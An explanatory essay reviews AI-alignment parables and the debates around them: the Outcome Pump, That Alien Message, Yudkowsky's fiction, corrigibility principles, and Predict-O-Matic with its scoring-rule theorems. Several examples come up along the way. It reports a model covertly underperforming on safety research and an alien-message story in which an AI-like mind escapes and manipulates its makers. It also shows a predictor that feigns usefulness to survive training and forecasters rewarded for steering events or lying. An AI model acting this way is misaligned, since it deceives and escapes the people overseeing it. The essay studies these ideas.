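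Barnett quotes MIRI researchers who said this would be hard too. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he called the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, a fairly realistic depiction of AI. He said the problem was that Mickey's instructions to the broom left out other things Mickey cares about. The broom does pursue the goal it was given, so the problem is with the goal itself.

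GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, in words anyone could read, and generally did what its users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett took this as evidence that value identification is easier than MIRI had made it sound, though not completely solved. He did not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values. He expected AI systems soon to be about as reliable as people at telling good outcomes from bad ones, and offered to bet on it. He thought the complexity of human values mostly shows that an AI has to learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand.

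### Knowing values and having them

An agent can know someone's values, and so predict what they would approve of, without sharing those values and acting on them. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, illustrates the difference with contraception. Natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, in a loose sense, but people who learn this don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

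Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that it is straightforward in theory to get human values into an AI's predictions, but not into its preferences. He compared GPT-4's grasp of human values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, an improvement to a part that was never the main problem. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misread him, since he had never said that MIRI expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people.

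As another participant restated the disagreement, Yudkowsky thinks human values are a small target because they take so many bits to describe, while Barnett thinks the description has become very short because code can now call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett called this reasonably accurate. Someone replied that code can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody considers progress on alignment. But a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the situation and is too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that decides.

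The Outcome Pump is a good test of Barnett's idea. Suppose the user connects it to a language model that reads a description of each future, and the pump resets unless the model approves. The model rejects the explosion and the fall, and somebody carries the mother out. It also rejects many bad outcomes that the user never thought of. This is much better than any list of bans, and the user didn't have to write down a morality.

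However, the pump now selects for outcomes the model approves, including bad ones it approves by mistake. How dangerous this is depends on how unlikely the wish was to begin with. Suppose the model would wrongly approve a bad outcome in one future in 100,000. If the original chance of a rescue was one in a thousand, the rescue is a hundred times as likely as the mistake, and the user should probably take the risk. But if the user wishes for something with an original chance of one in a billion, such as a cure for their mother's rare disease by morning, the mistake is 10,000 times as likely as the cure.

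Yudkowsky made a similar point without the arithmetic. He wrote that nobody can connect an AI directly to a function, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI may find that it can drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett thinks people can keep control of the judging, because evaluating an answer tends to be easier than producing one and because other AI tools can help them. They disagree about how real systems will behave, and the parable can't settle that.

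It is also hard to say whether GPT-4 has values of its own. Yudkowsky's reply treats its good answers as predictions, but Barnett stresses that it both understands instructions and carries them out. One commenter asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts what people prefer and doesn't also prefer it. Good behavior alone doesn't show which is true, since a system might behave well for either reason.

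The two do not always go together. Another commenter asked ChatGPT for a non-rhyming poem every week for about a year. It kept writing rhymes, although it could identify which words rhymed and an older, less capable model had no trouble with the task. In a more serious case, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

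*Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved?*, a question posted on LessWrong in January 2025, distinguishes describing a rescue from carrying one out in another way. A language model can explain how to save a grandmother from a burning house without suggesting anything bizarre, but the poster points out that no robot could yet carry her out as safely as a human firefighter. The poster therefore counts the good advice as progress at most.

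### Does complexity make alignment hard?

Yudkowsky meant the parable to support a larger argument that the complexity of human values makes them harder to give to an AI. How much difficulty this complexity adds is less clear than it seems.

Suppose developers had no influence over an AI's goal, and each bit of it were set at random. A particular goal that takes 100 bits to describe would come up about once in a million trillion trillion tries (2 to the 100th power). If it took 10,000 bits, the practical result would be the same. A commenter pointed out that an argument of this kind would work about as well if human values were simple. The problem is that developers have no way to give an AI a goal they have chosen, which Soares has said is most of the alignment problem. Complexity matters more if developers have partial control, for instance if they could reliably set a few bits but not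 thousands.

Barnett's short description of human values may also help less than he hopes. As an AI learns more, human values become easier to describe in terms of what it already knows, but so do other goals. Suppose pointing to human values now takes only 20 bits, pointing to "whatever the raters will approve" takes 10, and each extra bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal. The wrong goal is then 1,024 times as likely as the right one, even though both descriptions are short. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real system, and human values could turn out to have the shorter description.

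### What the text supports

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the parable. He complained that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He said its point was that human values are algorithmically complex, which affects what people would have to make a superintelligence want.

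The 2007 text supports Yudkowsky on understanding, because he never claims in it that a machine couldn't learn what people value. The pump does exactly what the user sets it to do, and he blames the wish, which specified distance when the user wanted their mother to live. He also writes that a safe genie "shares all your judgment criteria", which is different from knowing them.

He is less convincing when he says that the example isn't about AI. Although it isn't literally about AI, the essay compares writing a wish to programming a chess machine, and considers what would happen at "higher levels of genie intelligence". Yudkowsky also told an early commenter that a powerful enough Outcome Pump could bring more powerful pumps into existence, and that trial and error could not control the resulting explosion in power. This is the familiar argument about self-improving AI, with a pump in place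 of the AI. These passages gave readers good reasons to take the parable as a story about AI.

Barnett's defenders are right that he never confused knowing values with having them. He draws the distinction several times, and his post now opens with a warning against misreading him on this point. As one defender pointed out, his argument barely depends on the parable. Barnett mentions it once while summarizing critics who do confuse knowing values with having them, and once to support a narrower point, that an AI's moral judgment would need to be only about as good as an ordinary person's. There he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a finite message could describe "all the judgments you would make". That reading is reasonable, although the wish for what I *should* wish for suggests that Yudkowsky may have had a higher standard in mind.

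In a later exchange under the parable, Barnett said that it clearly portrays an outer alignment problem and makes that problem look harder than it is. Yudkowsky objected that the term didn't exist in 2007, and that he was showing only that people can't say what they want in crisp physical terms. The term still fits, because the user chooses a goal that doesn't match what they want. But Yudkowsky's description of the essay is also accurate. The user writes the wish by hand, in terms of distances and photographs, and its failure doesn't show that it would be hard for a machine to learn the same values from examples.

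### A pump that could talk

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later criticized the wider case that Yudkowsky and Soares make, including their analogies, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Barnett's complaint about the parable was milder. He said that parables are rarely wrong in a strict sense, and that he was disputing the conclusions many people had drawn from this one.

The form of the story did invite the misreading, mainly because the pump neither knows what people value nor wants it. When it blows up the building, a reader can blame either lack, and the story doesn't show which one matters. The genies make this worse, because readers already know tales in which a genie takes somebody's words too literally, and they naturally assume that a better listener would have granted the wish properly. The essay states its claim about complexity outright, but it leaves out the step Yudkowsky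 now emphasizes, that a superintelligence could know perfectly well what humans value and still not want it. Readers therefore had to work out for themselves how the parable bears on AI.

The story would have been clearer if the pump could talk. In that version, the user explains the emergency, and the pump correctly answers that they want their mother alive and unhurt and would be horrified if the building exploded. But the user has still set the reset probability by her distance from the building's center, and the gas main explodes. Readers would be unlikely to take this version as a claim that machines won't understand people, or to think that GPT-4 had refuted it by giving sensible answers. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has said that the pump's lack of language was never essential, and that a pump good at conversation would still need the right content in its goals.

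In 2007 it would have been hard to see that the story needed this change. No machine could talk sensibly about a rescue, so failing to understand people looked much the same as not caring about them. Yudkowsky has said that he and his colleagues didn't foresee GPT-4 and so didn't word their explanations to prevent this misunderstanding. One reader disliked the 2024 note for a different reason. He thought Yudkowsky had reduced a glorious parable about AI and genies to a point about algorithmic complexity.

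## Yudkowsky's fiction and the summaries of the Sequences

Yudkowsky summarized his own parable of the Outcome Pump in a note he added in 2024, but other people have summarized most of the Sequences. His story about a message from the stars now exists as an essay, a one-paragraph summary, an abridgement and an animated film, and a physicist has checked its best-known sentence.

### Physics from flickering stars

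Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to flicker, with a single star becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer about once a second. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, but the changes are synchronized only as seen from Earth.

People write the changes down as ones and zeros. The digits come in groups of 32, and after 512 groups the sequence nearly repeats, so they lay the groups out in a grid with 512 columns. After about seven weeks and 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, the flickering stops.

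Ten years pass before a second grid arrives, and by then two theories are left. The grid is either a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or the starting state of a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change in steps by a fixed rule. Researchers worry about theories that merely fit what everyone has already seen, so they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The second grid rules out the known automaton theories within its first 128 bits. The third shows how the objects accelerate, which forces a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

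Yudkowsky interrupts the story here to give his moral, which is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. When the story resumes, the senders turn out to be tentacled creatures trying to teach humanity to say "rock". They are running our universe on a computer, they aren't very bright, and they think extremely slowly. People decide to play dumb. They talk the aliens into giving them Internet access, read their physics papers, and trick one of them into mixing some vials that arrive in the mail, which produces nanomachines under human control. This takes three of the aliens' days and half a billion human years, so the people are living about 60 billion times as fast. The people represent an AI, and the aliens represent its developers.

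The general claim is that a mind much faster and better at reasoning than its makers could learn far more from a little data than they expect, and could act on it before they noticed. Yudkowsky was answering people who object that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, and he agrees that the limit exists. On average, one bit rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Thirty bits could therefore pick out one possibility in a billion at best, and the first grid alone has more than four million bits. Repeated bits add nothing, and neither do bits uncorrelated with what one wants to know.

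Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of data is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every explanation a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that don't fit the data. It would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky complains that people hear that a limit exists and assume it must be close to what they are used to. He points out that a supernova's power also has a limit, but a fireproof suit wouldn't protect someone from it.

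This part of the argument is sound without the aliens. The story makes the conclusion feel possible through events that Yudkowsky made up. He decided that the five-dimensional theory was correct, so the physicists' success is fictional evidence in his own sense of the term. Two early readers were reminded of Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, in which scientists also study a message from the stars but mostly fail to understand it, and neither story is evidence of how a real attempt would go.

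Other readers objected that the people in the story can draw on their own world and centuries of physics and biology, whereas a mind that had only ever seen the grids would have nothing to compare them with. Yudkowsky thinks people would have invented the mathematics anyway, but he has a weaker answer for the rest of their knowledge. But as one reader pointed out, an AI that could read the Internet would start with all of humanity's knowledge, so the comparison still roughly holds for that kind of AI.

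Someone else warned readers not to change their beliefs because of a work of fiction, particularly their beliefs about how much faster than people an AI would think. The reply was that such stories help against a specific mistake, treating "I can't easily think of how this could be true" as evidence that it is false. It seems to me that the story can do this, since describing one way it could be true is enough to answer a person who can't imagine any.

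### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky follows the moral with the line that people quote. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. Such a mind revises its beliefs exactly according to probability theory, and general relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. Yudkowsky adds that the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's mechanics might rank higher, and that a bent blade of grass might be enough to suggest it from the first frame.

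In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who posts under that name on LessWrong and other forums, wrote an essay of about 3,000 words on this passage. In it, titotal grants that a superintelligence could infer a lot from very little data. If an apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its center shift more than points near its edge, and some patches disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. This is enough to suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. Later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

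Newton's law of gravity is much harder to infer, because it applies to the attraction between all masses, and a film of two apples falling side by side shows no sign that they attract each other. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a meter apart, the pull between them is about three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed very heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

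To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that something off screen is about 10 to the 25th power times as heavy as the apple. The frames would fit just as well if the ground pulled on everything equally, or if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's takes even more precise measurements. Newton's theory gets the slow turning of Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds a century, or about 0.012 degrees.

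titotal also played a trick on the reader. The essay opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Near the end it turns out that both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

In reply, one commenter pointed out that any evidence an AI saw for Newton's law would fit Einstein's theory equally well, so the choice would depend on which was simpler. The commenter added that a mind as used to curved geometry as people are to flat geometry might find Einstein's theory no more complicated. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is easier to simulate. The commenter replied that a law can be short to state and still slow to compute, and that only the length of the statement counts as simplicity here. titotal conceded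 that general relativity could be called the simplest theory for somebody who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for a mind that had only three pictures to work from.

That concession also deals with a point from *Einstein's Speed*, the essay Yudkowsky published just before the story. The essay stresses that Einstein found his theory by armchair reasoning and used Mercury's orbit only to check it. This is a good reason to think that a strong reasoner needs less evidence than scientists usually demand, but Einstein's reasoning started from two centuries of other people's experiments.

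Another commenter argued that a few images should provide plenty of data to find the laws of physics, since the images contain megabytes and the laws might fit into less than a kilobyte. But an explanation of a picture also has to specify that there is a camera, a planet and an apple. To use invented numbers, the true laws might take 5,000 bits and the rest 100,000, while a crude rule about a red patch that slides downward faster and faster might take 20,000 bits in all. Under Solomonoff induction, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting weight, so the crude rule starts with far more weight, and three frames may not contain enough detail to overcome that advantage.

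Whether Yudkowsky's sentence is false depends on what he meant by "as a hypothesis". titotal took him to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a fairly high probability, which is more than he wrote. If he meant only that the theory would be somewhere on its list, he may well be right, but then the frames of the apple add very little, because a mind that goes through all the simple theories would have listed this one before seeing them. The sentence supports his moral about efficient use of data only if the frames make the theory noticeably more likely, and given the physics, they don't. The commenter who defended Einstein's theory as simple declined to defend the claim about the three frames.

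People have tried easier versions of the task in the story. In June 2022 a LessWrong user posted a file of binary data in no standard format and challenged others to say what it represented, and at least one person worked it out. The solvers had an advantage over the people in the story because the file came from their own world. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University described a program that found equations for the conservation of energy from the tracked motion of swinging pendulums. The program used measurements from a well-chosen experiment, the kind of data titotal says no amount of intelligence can replace.

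However, the escape in the story doesn't depend on the apple. By the time the humans build anything, they have watched the aliens for ages and read the results of alien experiments. titotal similarly says that real AI systems would never be as short of data as a mind with two or three frames.

### What the summaries keep

LessWrong's wiki has a three-sentence summary of the story, which a user reposted in 2012 in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* to start a new discussion. The summary begins with Einstein's inefficiency, then states that a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could deduce "principles on the order of Galilean gravity" from one or two frames of a picture. Galileo's principle is that falling things accelerate at a constant rate, a far more modest discovery than general relativity. The summary mentions neither a superintelligence nor an escape.

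It is more cautious than the original about what people could discover, but it gets the number of frames wrong. A dropped stone falls about 5 meters in the first second and 20 meters in the first two. Someone who sees it only at the start and after one second can't tell whether it is speeding up or moving at a steady 5 meters per second. A third frame, at two seconds, shows that it is speeding up, because it has fallen 20 meters rather than 10. Checking that the acceleration is constant takes a fourth. The physicists in Yudkowsky's story also have to wait for the third grid.

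The LessWrong user Quaerendo later abridged the Sequences into a book to make them more accessible. The part that covers this story, *The fourth book of rationality* (2018), restores the superintelligence and gives the human team thirty years and "two or three frames". But it also says that a superintelligence "could invent Newtonian mechanics the instant it sees an apple fall". Replacing Einstein with Newton makes the claim sound more reasonable, but the abridgement omits the third frame and the "perhaps", so a reader would not know that Yudkowsky was talking about one hypothesis among several.

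Rational Animations' animated film *That Alien Message* (September 2024) uses a script by Arthur Frost, which Yudkowsky reviewed. Frost cut the apple but kept the escape, and he made the reasoning easier to follow. His narrator explains that two snapshots can't reveal acceleration, and that the physicists assumed from the start that the patterns would be simple. The physicists could not have made progress without that assumption, but the original leaves it mostly to its discussion of Solomonoff induction. The script never mentions AI, so viewers have to draw the parallel themselves.

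An automatically generated six-point summary appears below the script on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. The summary covers the code, the aliens and the escape, but contains no general claim.

| Version | What someone learns from a few frames | Stated qualification | Is AI mentioned? | Is there an escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay, 2008 | General relativity | One hypothesis, perhaps not the leading one | Yes | Yes |
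| Wiki summary | Galilean gravity | "On the order of" | No | No |
| Quaerendo's abridgement, 2018 | Newtonian mechanics | None for the superintelligence | Yes | No |
| Frost's script, 2024 | Most of the physics of another universe | The patterns must be simple | No | Yes |
| Automatic summary of the script | "Alien physics and technology" | None | No | Yes |

The wiki's summarizer understandably left out the AI, because Yudkowsky never states the argument about AI in a sentence that could be copied. That argument connects the plot to the moral. The moral he does state is about Einstein, and it comes in the middle, before the aliens turn out to be stupid. One reader told him to move it to the end because people would stop reading there. The essay also sits between two essays about Einstein, in a group of the Sequences called *Science and Rationality*. A summary based on the moral and the context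 would therefore roughly match the wiki's, while one based on the plot would resemble the automatic version.

An editor can shorten the Sequences without losing qualifications such as "perhaps" by leaving out some essays and printing the others whole. LessWrong did this with a selection of 50 essays that takes about eight hours to read. Its readers may still miss an argument that Yudkowsky made in a neighboring essay that was left out.

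### Three longer stories

In *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella Yudkowsky published in early 2009, a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer, and consider eating them central to morality. The Super Happy People have abolished suffering among themselves and are far more powerful than the other two species. In the central scene, they propose that humans give up pain, that the Babyeaters eat their young only before the young become conscious, and that, to be fair to the Babyeaters, everyone else also start eating unconscious young.

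The scene illustrates the orthogonality thesis. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, the Super Happy People are kind, honest and reasonable, yet the humans are still horrified by what they want. A reader who expects any sufficiently advanced mind to arrive at human values has to explain where the aliens' reasoning went wrong. Yudkowsky wrote one ending in which humanity accepts the change and another in which the crew blows up an inhabited star system to prevent it. He labeled the second the "true" ending, so readers can tell which he preferred, but they see both choices carried out.

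*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published in installments from 2010 to 2015, is about a Harry Potter who was raised by a scientist and studies magic by experiment. Near the end, Voldemort captures Harry. Voldemort has heard prophecies that Harry will destroy the world, so before trying to kill him, he makes Harry take an Unbreakable Vow, a promise enforced by magic. Harry must vow to take no chances of destroying the world. He may make an exception only if the Vow itself seems to be leading to the world's end and a friend agrees after Harry has honestly explained the matter.

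Voldemort's vow for Harry is better drafted than any wish the user of the Outcome Pump makes. Voldemort assumes that a clever, well-meaning person could still make an irreversible mistake. He writes a general rule rather than a list of forbidden acts, and he doesn't let Harry be the only judge of the exceptions. The scene's weakness as an account of alignment is that magic handles the hardest part, binding Harry to the words in the sense Voldemort intended once he has spoken them. AI developers can quickly write a similar rule, but they have no equivalent way to make a system adopt it, which is the problem of inner alignment.

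*Planecrash*, also called *Project Lawful*, is a very long collaborative novel that Yudkowsky began in 2021 with a co-author who writes as lintamande. Its hero, Keltham, wakes up in a fantasy world after a plane crash. He comes from dath ilan, an imaginary Earth whose people are much better at reasoning and cooperating. LessWrong's blurb for a review of the book recommends it because its characters are unusually competent and it sets out Yudkowsky's whole worldview.

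One passage gives dath ilan's principles for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Instrumental convergence makes this difficult, since most goals give a system a reason to resist correction. The principles describe a machine that does only one dangerous job, with limits on the space, time and effort involved. It should stop at a good enough result rather than look for the most extreme one. It should not model other minds in detail, since this would help it manipulate its operators, who should be able to shut it down at any point.

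In June 2022, before he released the passage, Yudkowsky challenged LessWrong users to write their own lists of such principles, and several did. He then posted his own list on the site, where people could compare and criticize the lists without having read the novel. The technical content lost nothing outside the novel, because the passage is essentially an essay set in a fictional world. A story could have added something by showing a character who tries to build the machine and finds that two of the principles conflict, but the passage has no such scene.

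### A novel beside a research program

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, came closer to that in *Red Heart* (2025), a spy novel about a secret Chinese project to build a corrigible AI. In 2024 he had published a series of technical essays, *Corrigibility as Singular Target*. He proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that no other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. Most researchers had treated corrigibility as a restriction on an AI with other goals. Harms also hoped that even a roughly corrigible system would help its developers find and fix its flaws.

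Corrigibility suits a novel because it is hard to define but easier to recognize in behavior. A definition may not distinguish an AI that obeys an order from one that helps its operator notice a mistake in the order, but a scene can show how differently they behave. The novel also raises the question of who gets to correct the AI, which the mathematics leaves open. If an AI faithfully serves a government's project, how much good it does depends on the people in charge.

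Harms kept his fiction separate from his technical writing. In November 2025 he published a list of serious flaws in his technical proposal, including one in its formal definition of corrigibility, although he still favored the general approach. Researchers can find a flaw in a formal definition by working out what it implies, but they could not have found this one by reading *Red Heart*, because the AI in the novel behaves as Harms imagined it would.

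### Characters who are right

A common criticism of Yudkowsky's fiction is that the characters who share his opinions win too easily. A physicist who blogged as su3su2u1 reviewed the Harry Potter book at length, and one of his complaints was that Harry lectures about science far more than he practices it. One of Harry's easy wins disproves the belief, held by everyone at Hogwarts, that a wizard can transform only a whole object. Harry transforms part of one after he pictures reality according to timeless physics, a disputed view in which time is not fundamental. This works because Yudkowsky decided that magic would respond to that view. The scene may improve a reader's opinion of timeless physics without providing any evidence for it.

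Other scenes are fairer. On the train to school, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and asks her to find it by testing other triples. She tries triples that fit her guess, hears "yes" each time, and gets it wrong, because the rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Harry wins again, but Yudkowsky took the puzzle from a real experiment, and readers can try it on a friend. The psychologist Peter Wason gave it to 29 students in 1960, and only six found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

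At the climax, Yudkowsky stopped the story with Harry surrounded by armed enemies and gave readers 60 hours to find a way out using only what the book had already established. He said they would get a shorter and sadder ending if they failed, but they succeeded. Their success shows that Harry's escape follows from the rules of the story and that other people could find it, but it doesn't show that his opinions are correct.

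### What the fiction did for readers

According to the EA Forum, writing fan fiction became Yudkowsky's main occupation around 2013. Some people have treated his fan fiction as a way to recruit. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies of his Harry Potter book to winners of mathematics olympiads.

The evidence that Yudkowsky's writing worked is mostly testimony. *Read the Sequences* (2022), a post on the EA Forum, says that many people who do valuable work in effective altruism first became interested through the Sequences or the Harry Potter book, but gives no figures. LessWrong's reader surveys in the early 2010s also found that a sizable minority had come to the site through the book. Such surveys miss people who read a few chapters, disliked the author and left. They also don't show whether those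 who stayed would have found the subject some other way, or how much they understood.

The comments under *That Alien Message* suggest that being moved by a story and understanding it don't always go together. One early reader, who already knew many of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI, wrote that he had never seen anything as convincing as this story and the essay before it. Another had nightmares. A third couldn't tell what the lesson was and offered three guesses, the first being that people who overcome their biases end up with paranoid delusions.

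## Two stories used in research: Predict-O-Matic and the diamond vault

Yudkowsky wrote most of his stories to explain conclusions he had already reached. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, used a story to look for flaws in ways of building AI, and so did the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Other researchers later turned parts of both stories into theorems.

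### The machine that predicts everything

In Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a start-up is building a machine that will answer any question about the future. An intern worries that people will act on its answers: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." Several answers could therefore come true, and the machine has to pick one. The founder suggests picking at random. The intern thinks the answers will matter too much to be left to chance and wants to teach the machine human values, but the founder is sure that customers would never trust a machine that chose their future for them. The founder decides that the machine will give whichever answer leads to the smallest prediction error, which sounds neutral.

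The intern keeps thinking and realizes that a calm, moderate world might be easy to predict, but so might a tyranny. The intern recalls Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". An engineer doubts that the machine could plan such an outcome, because its internal model doesn't separate a prediction from the event it predicts. Demski also brings in prediction markets, where a trader can bet on something unlikely and then make it happen. Near the end, he tells the story from inside the machine, where one part has learned to think strategically. That part gives useful answers so that training will keep it, but distorts a few for its own purposes.

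The founder's rule is an example of outer alignment failure, because the company chose the wrong goal. The strategic machine is an example of inner alignment failure. One reader disliked that part because a machine that gives up accuracy to influence people seemed to contradict the rest of the story.

### Two accurate forecasts

The abstract problem is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose that if the machine gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning, both sides campaign hard and the chance is 50%. If it announces 95%, the rival's donors and volunteers give up and the chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning they are accurate once people have reacted to them.

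Suppose also that the company trains the machine with the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the forecast is p and the actual chance is q, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). As long as forecasts can't affect q, the machine does best by announcing exactly q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. But here the machine can affect q:

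- At 50%, it expects 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- At 95%, it expects 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = −0.20.

Scores closer to zero are better, so a machine that maximizes its score announces 95% and decides the election. It does this without lying or favoring the candidate. A forecast of 5% would have scored just as well if it would also have come true.

The economist Herbert Simon studied this problem for election polls in 1954. He showed that there is always at least one figure that will come true if a pollster publishes it and that won't change the winner. There may also be figures that come true and do change the winner. A pollster could choose between these figures deliberately, but the founder in Demski's story lets a score determine the choice, without realizing that some self-fulfilling predictions score higher than others.

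*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a LessWrong post, collects such cases. In 2014 a forecast warned of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention, and it helped prompt the response that kept the number far lower. In 2017 an unknown pollster released a survey that put the singer Kid Rock ahead in a Michigan Senate race. On the betting site PredictIt, shares in his opponent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing the day at 70. LessWrong's curators praised the post for finding real instances of something Demski had supported only with "a vivid illustration". The cases show that forecasts change events and that people may fake them for fun or profit, but none involves what most worried the intern in the story, a machine that learned to steer events because its training rewarded accuracy.

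### Would a predictor really do this?

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that an ordinary predictor wouldn't look for self-fulfilling forecasts. A stock analyst about to call a company overvalued may realize that publishing that opinion will lower the share price, and look for something to write that will still be true after people have read it. A program that only looks for patterns in its data wouldn't take the extra step of searching for such a forecast, even if some of the data described the program itself. Maxwell offered $100 to the first person who could explain clearly how such a program might still go wrong.

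In the comments, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the disagreement depended on how developers train the machine. If they train it on records of the past, its predictions can't change the records. If they let it make a prediction, wait to see what happens and then adjust it, training will favor versions that make self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell accepted this but had been thinking of the first kind of training. Finnveden thought developers might switch to the second kind while believing they were still using the first. So the danger depends at least as much on how the company trains the machine as on how clever it is.

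Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, described a machine that drifts toward self-fulfilling predictions even though it assumes its predictions have no effect. Each day it predicts either A or B. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine estimates how often each outcome happens and predicts each one that often. If it predicts B on half of all days, B happens on 50.5% of them, so it begins to predict B slightly more often. Eventually it predicts B every day and is always right.

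Demski added that something similar could happen with a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts. The person's habits become a little more regular, the machine learns them, and its next predictions make them more regular still, though neither the person nor the machine is trying to bring this about.

### What the theorems cover

To study the problem mathematically, researchers replaced the start-up with a function f. If the machine announces a probability p, people react, and the actual probability becomes f(p). A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p.

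Treutlein and Hudson proved in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* that the election example is typical. Under any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, a fixed point farther from 50% scores better. The logarithmic score illustrates the proof's two steps. An accurate forecast of 60% has an expected score of −0.67. If the actual chance rises to 70% while the machine still predicts 60%, its expected score improves to −0.63, because the outcome it considered more likely now happens more often. Correcting the forecast to 70% improves the score again, to −0.61, because the rule rewards accuracy.

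They also found that the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point, so the machine has an incentive to give inaccurate forecasts as well as to steer events. They compare it to a trader who owns many shares that pay $1 if a candidate wins. If buying more shares at too high a price makes a win more likely, the trader may lose a little on the new shares but gain more on the old ones. Chan (2022) had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper scoring rules can reward an expert for manipulating events.

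Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance of a run is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Working out the logarithmic score for a few forecasts gives the following:

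| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | −0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

The forecast that scores best is about 97%. A machine that maximized this score would exaggerate the danger and very probably cause the run, even though a forecast of 10% would have been right.

Better scoring rules can help only to a limited extent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if there are two outcomes and a known limit on how sharply people react to the forecast, some rule will bring the forecast with the best expected score as close to the truth as anyone likes. No rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Even with two, the rule must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near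 two-thirds and a few cents near one-half.

Another approach, which Treutlein and Hudson study in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, is to train the machine to match its forecast to the world without giving it credit for changing the world. On the bank's curve, a forecast of 50% makes the actual chance 47.6%, which becomes the next forecast, and the forecasts keep falling until they reach 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, they climb to 90%. Both end up accurate, but whether the bank survives depends on the first forecast. This is not much better than the random choice that the intern objected to.

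Separate forecasts for each thing people might do can be right even when no single forecast can. For example, a warning of many Covid cases may lead to social distancing that prevents them, but one forecast with distancing and one without can both be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the forecaster can still gain by lying. Suppose that one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 25%, and that a patient takes whichever the forecaster rates higher. The forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between forecast and result, which averages 0.25 for an honest forecaster. If the forecaster claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the patient takes the worse one. Its result is easier to predict, so the average penalty falls to 0.19. The lie goes undiscovered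 because nobody tries the better treatment.

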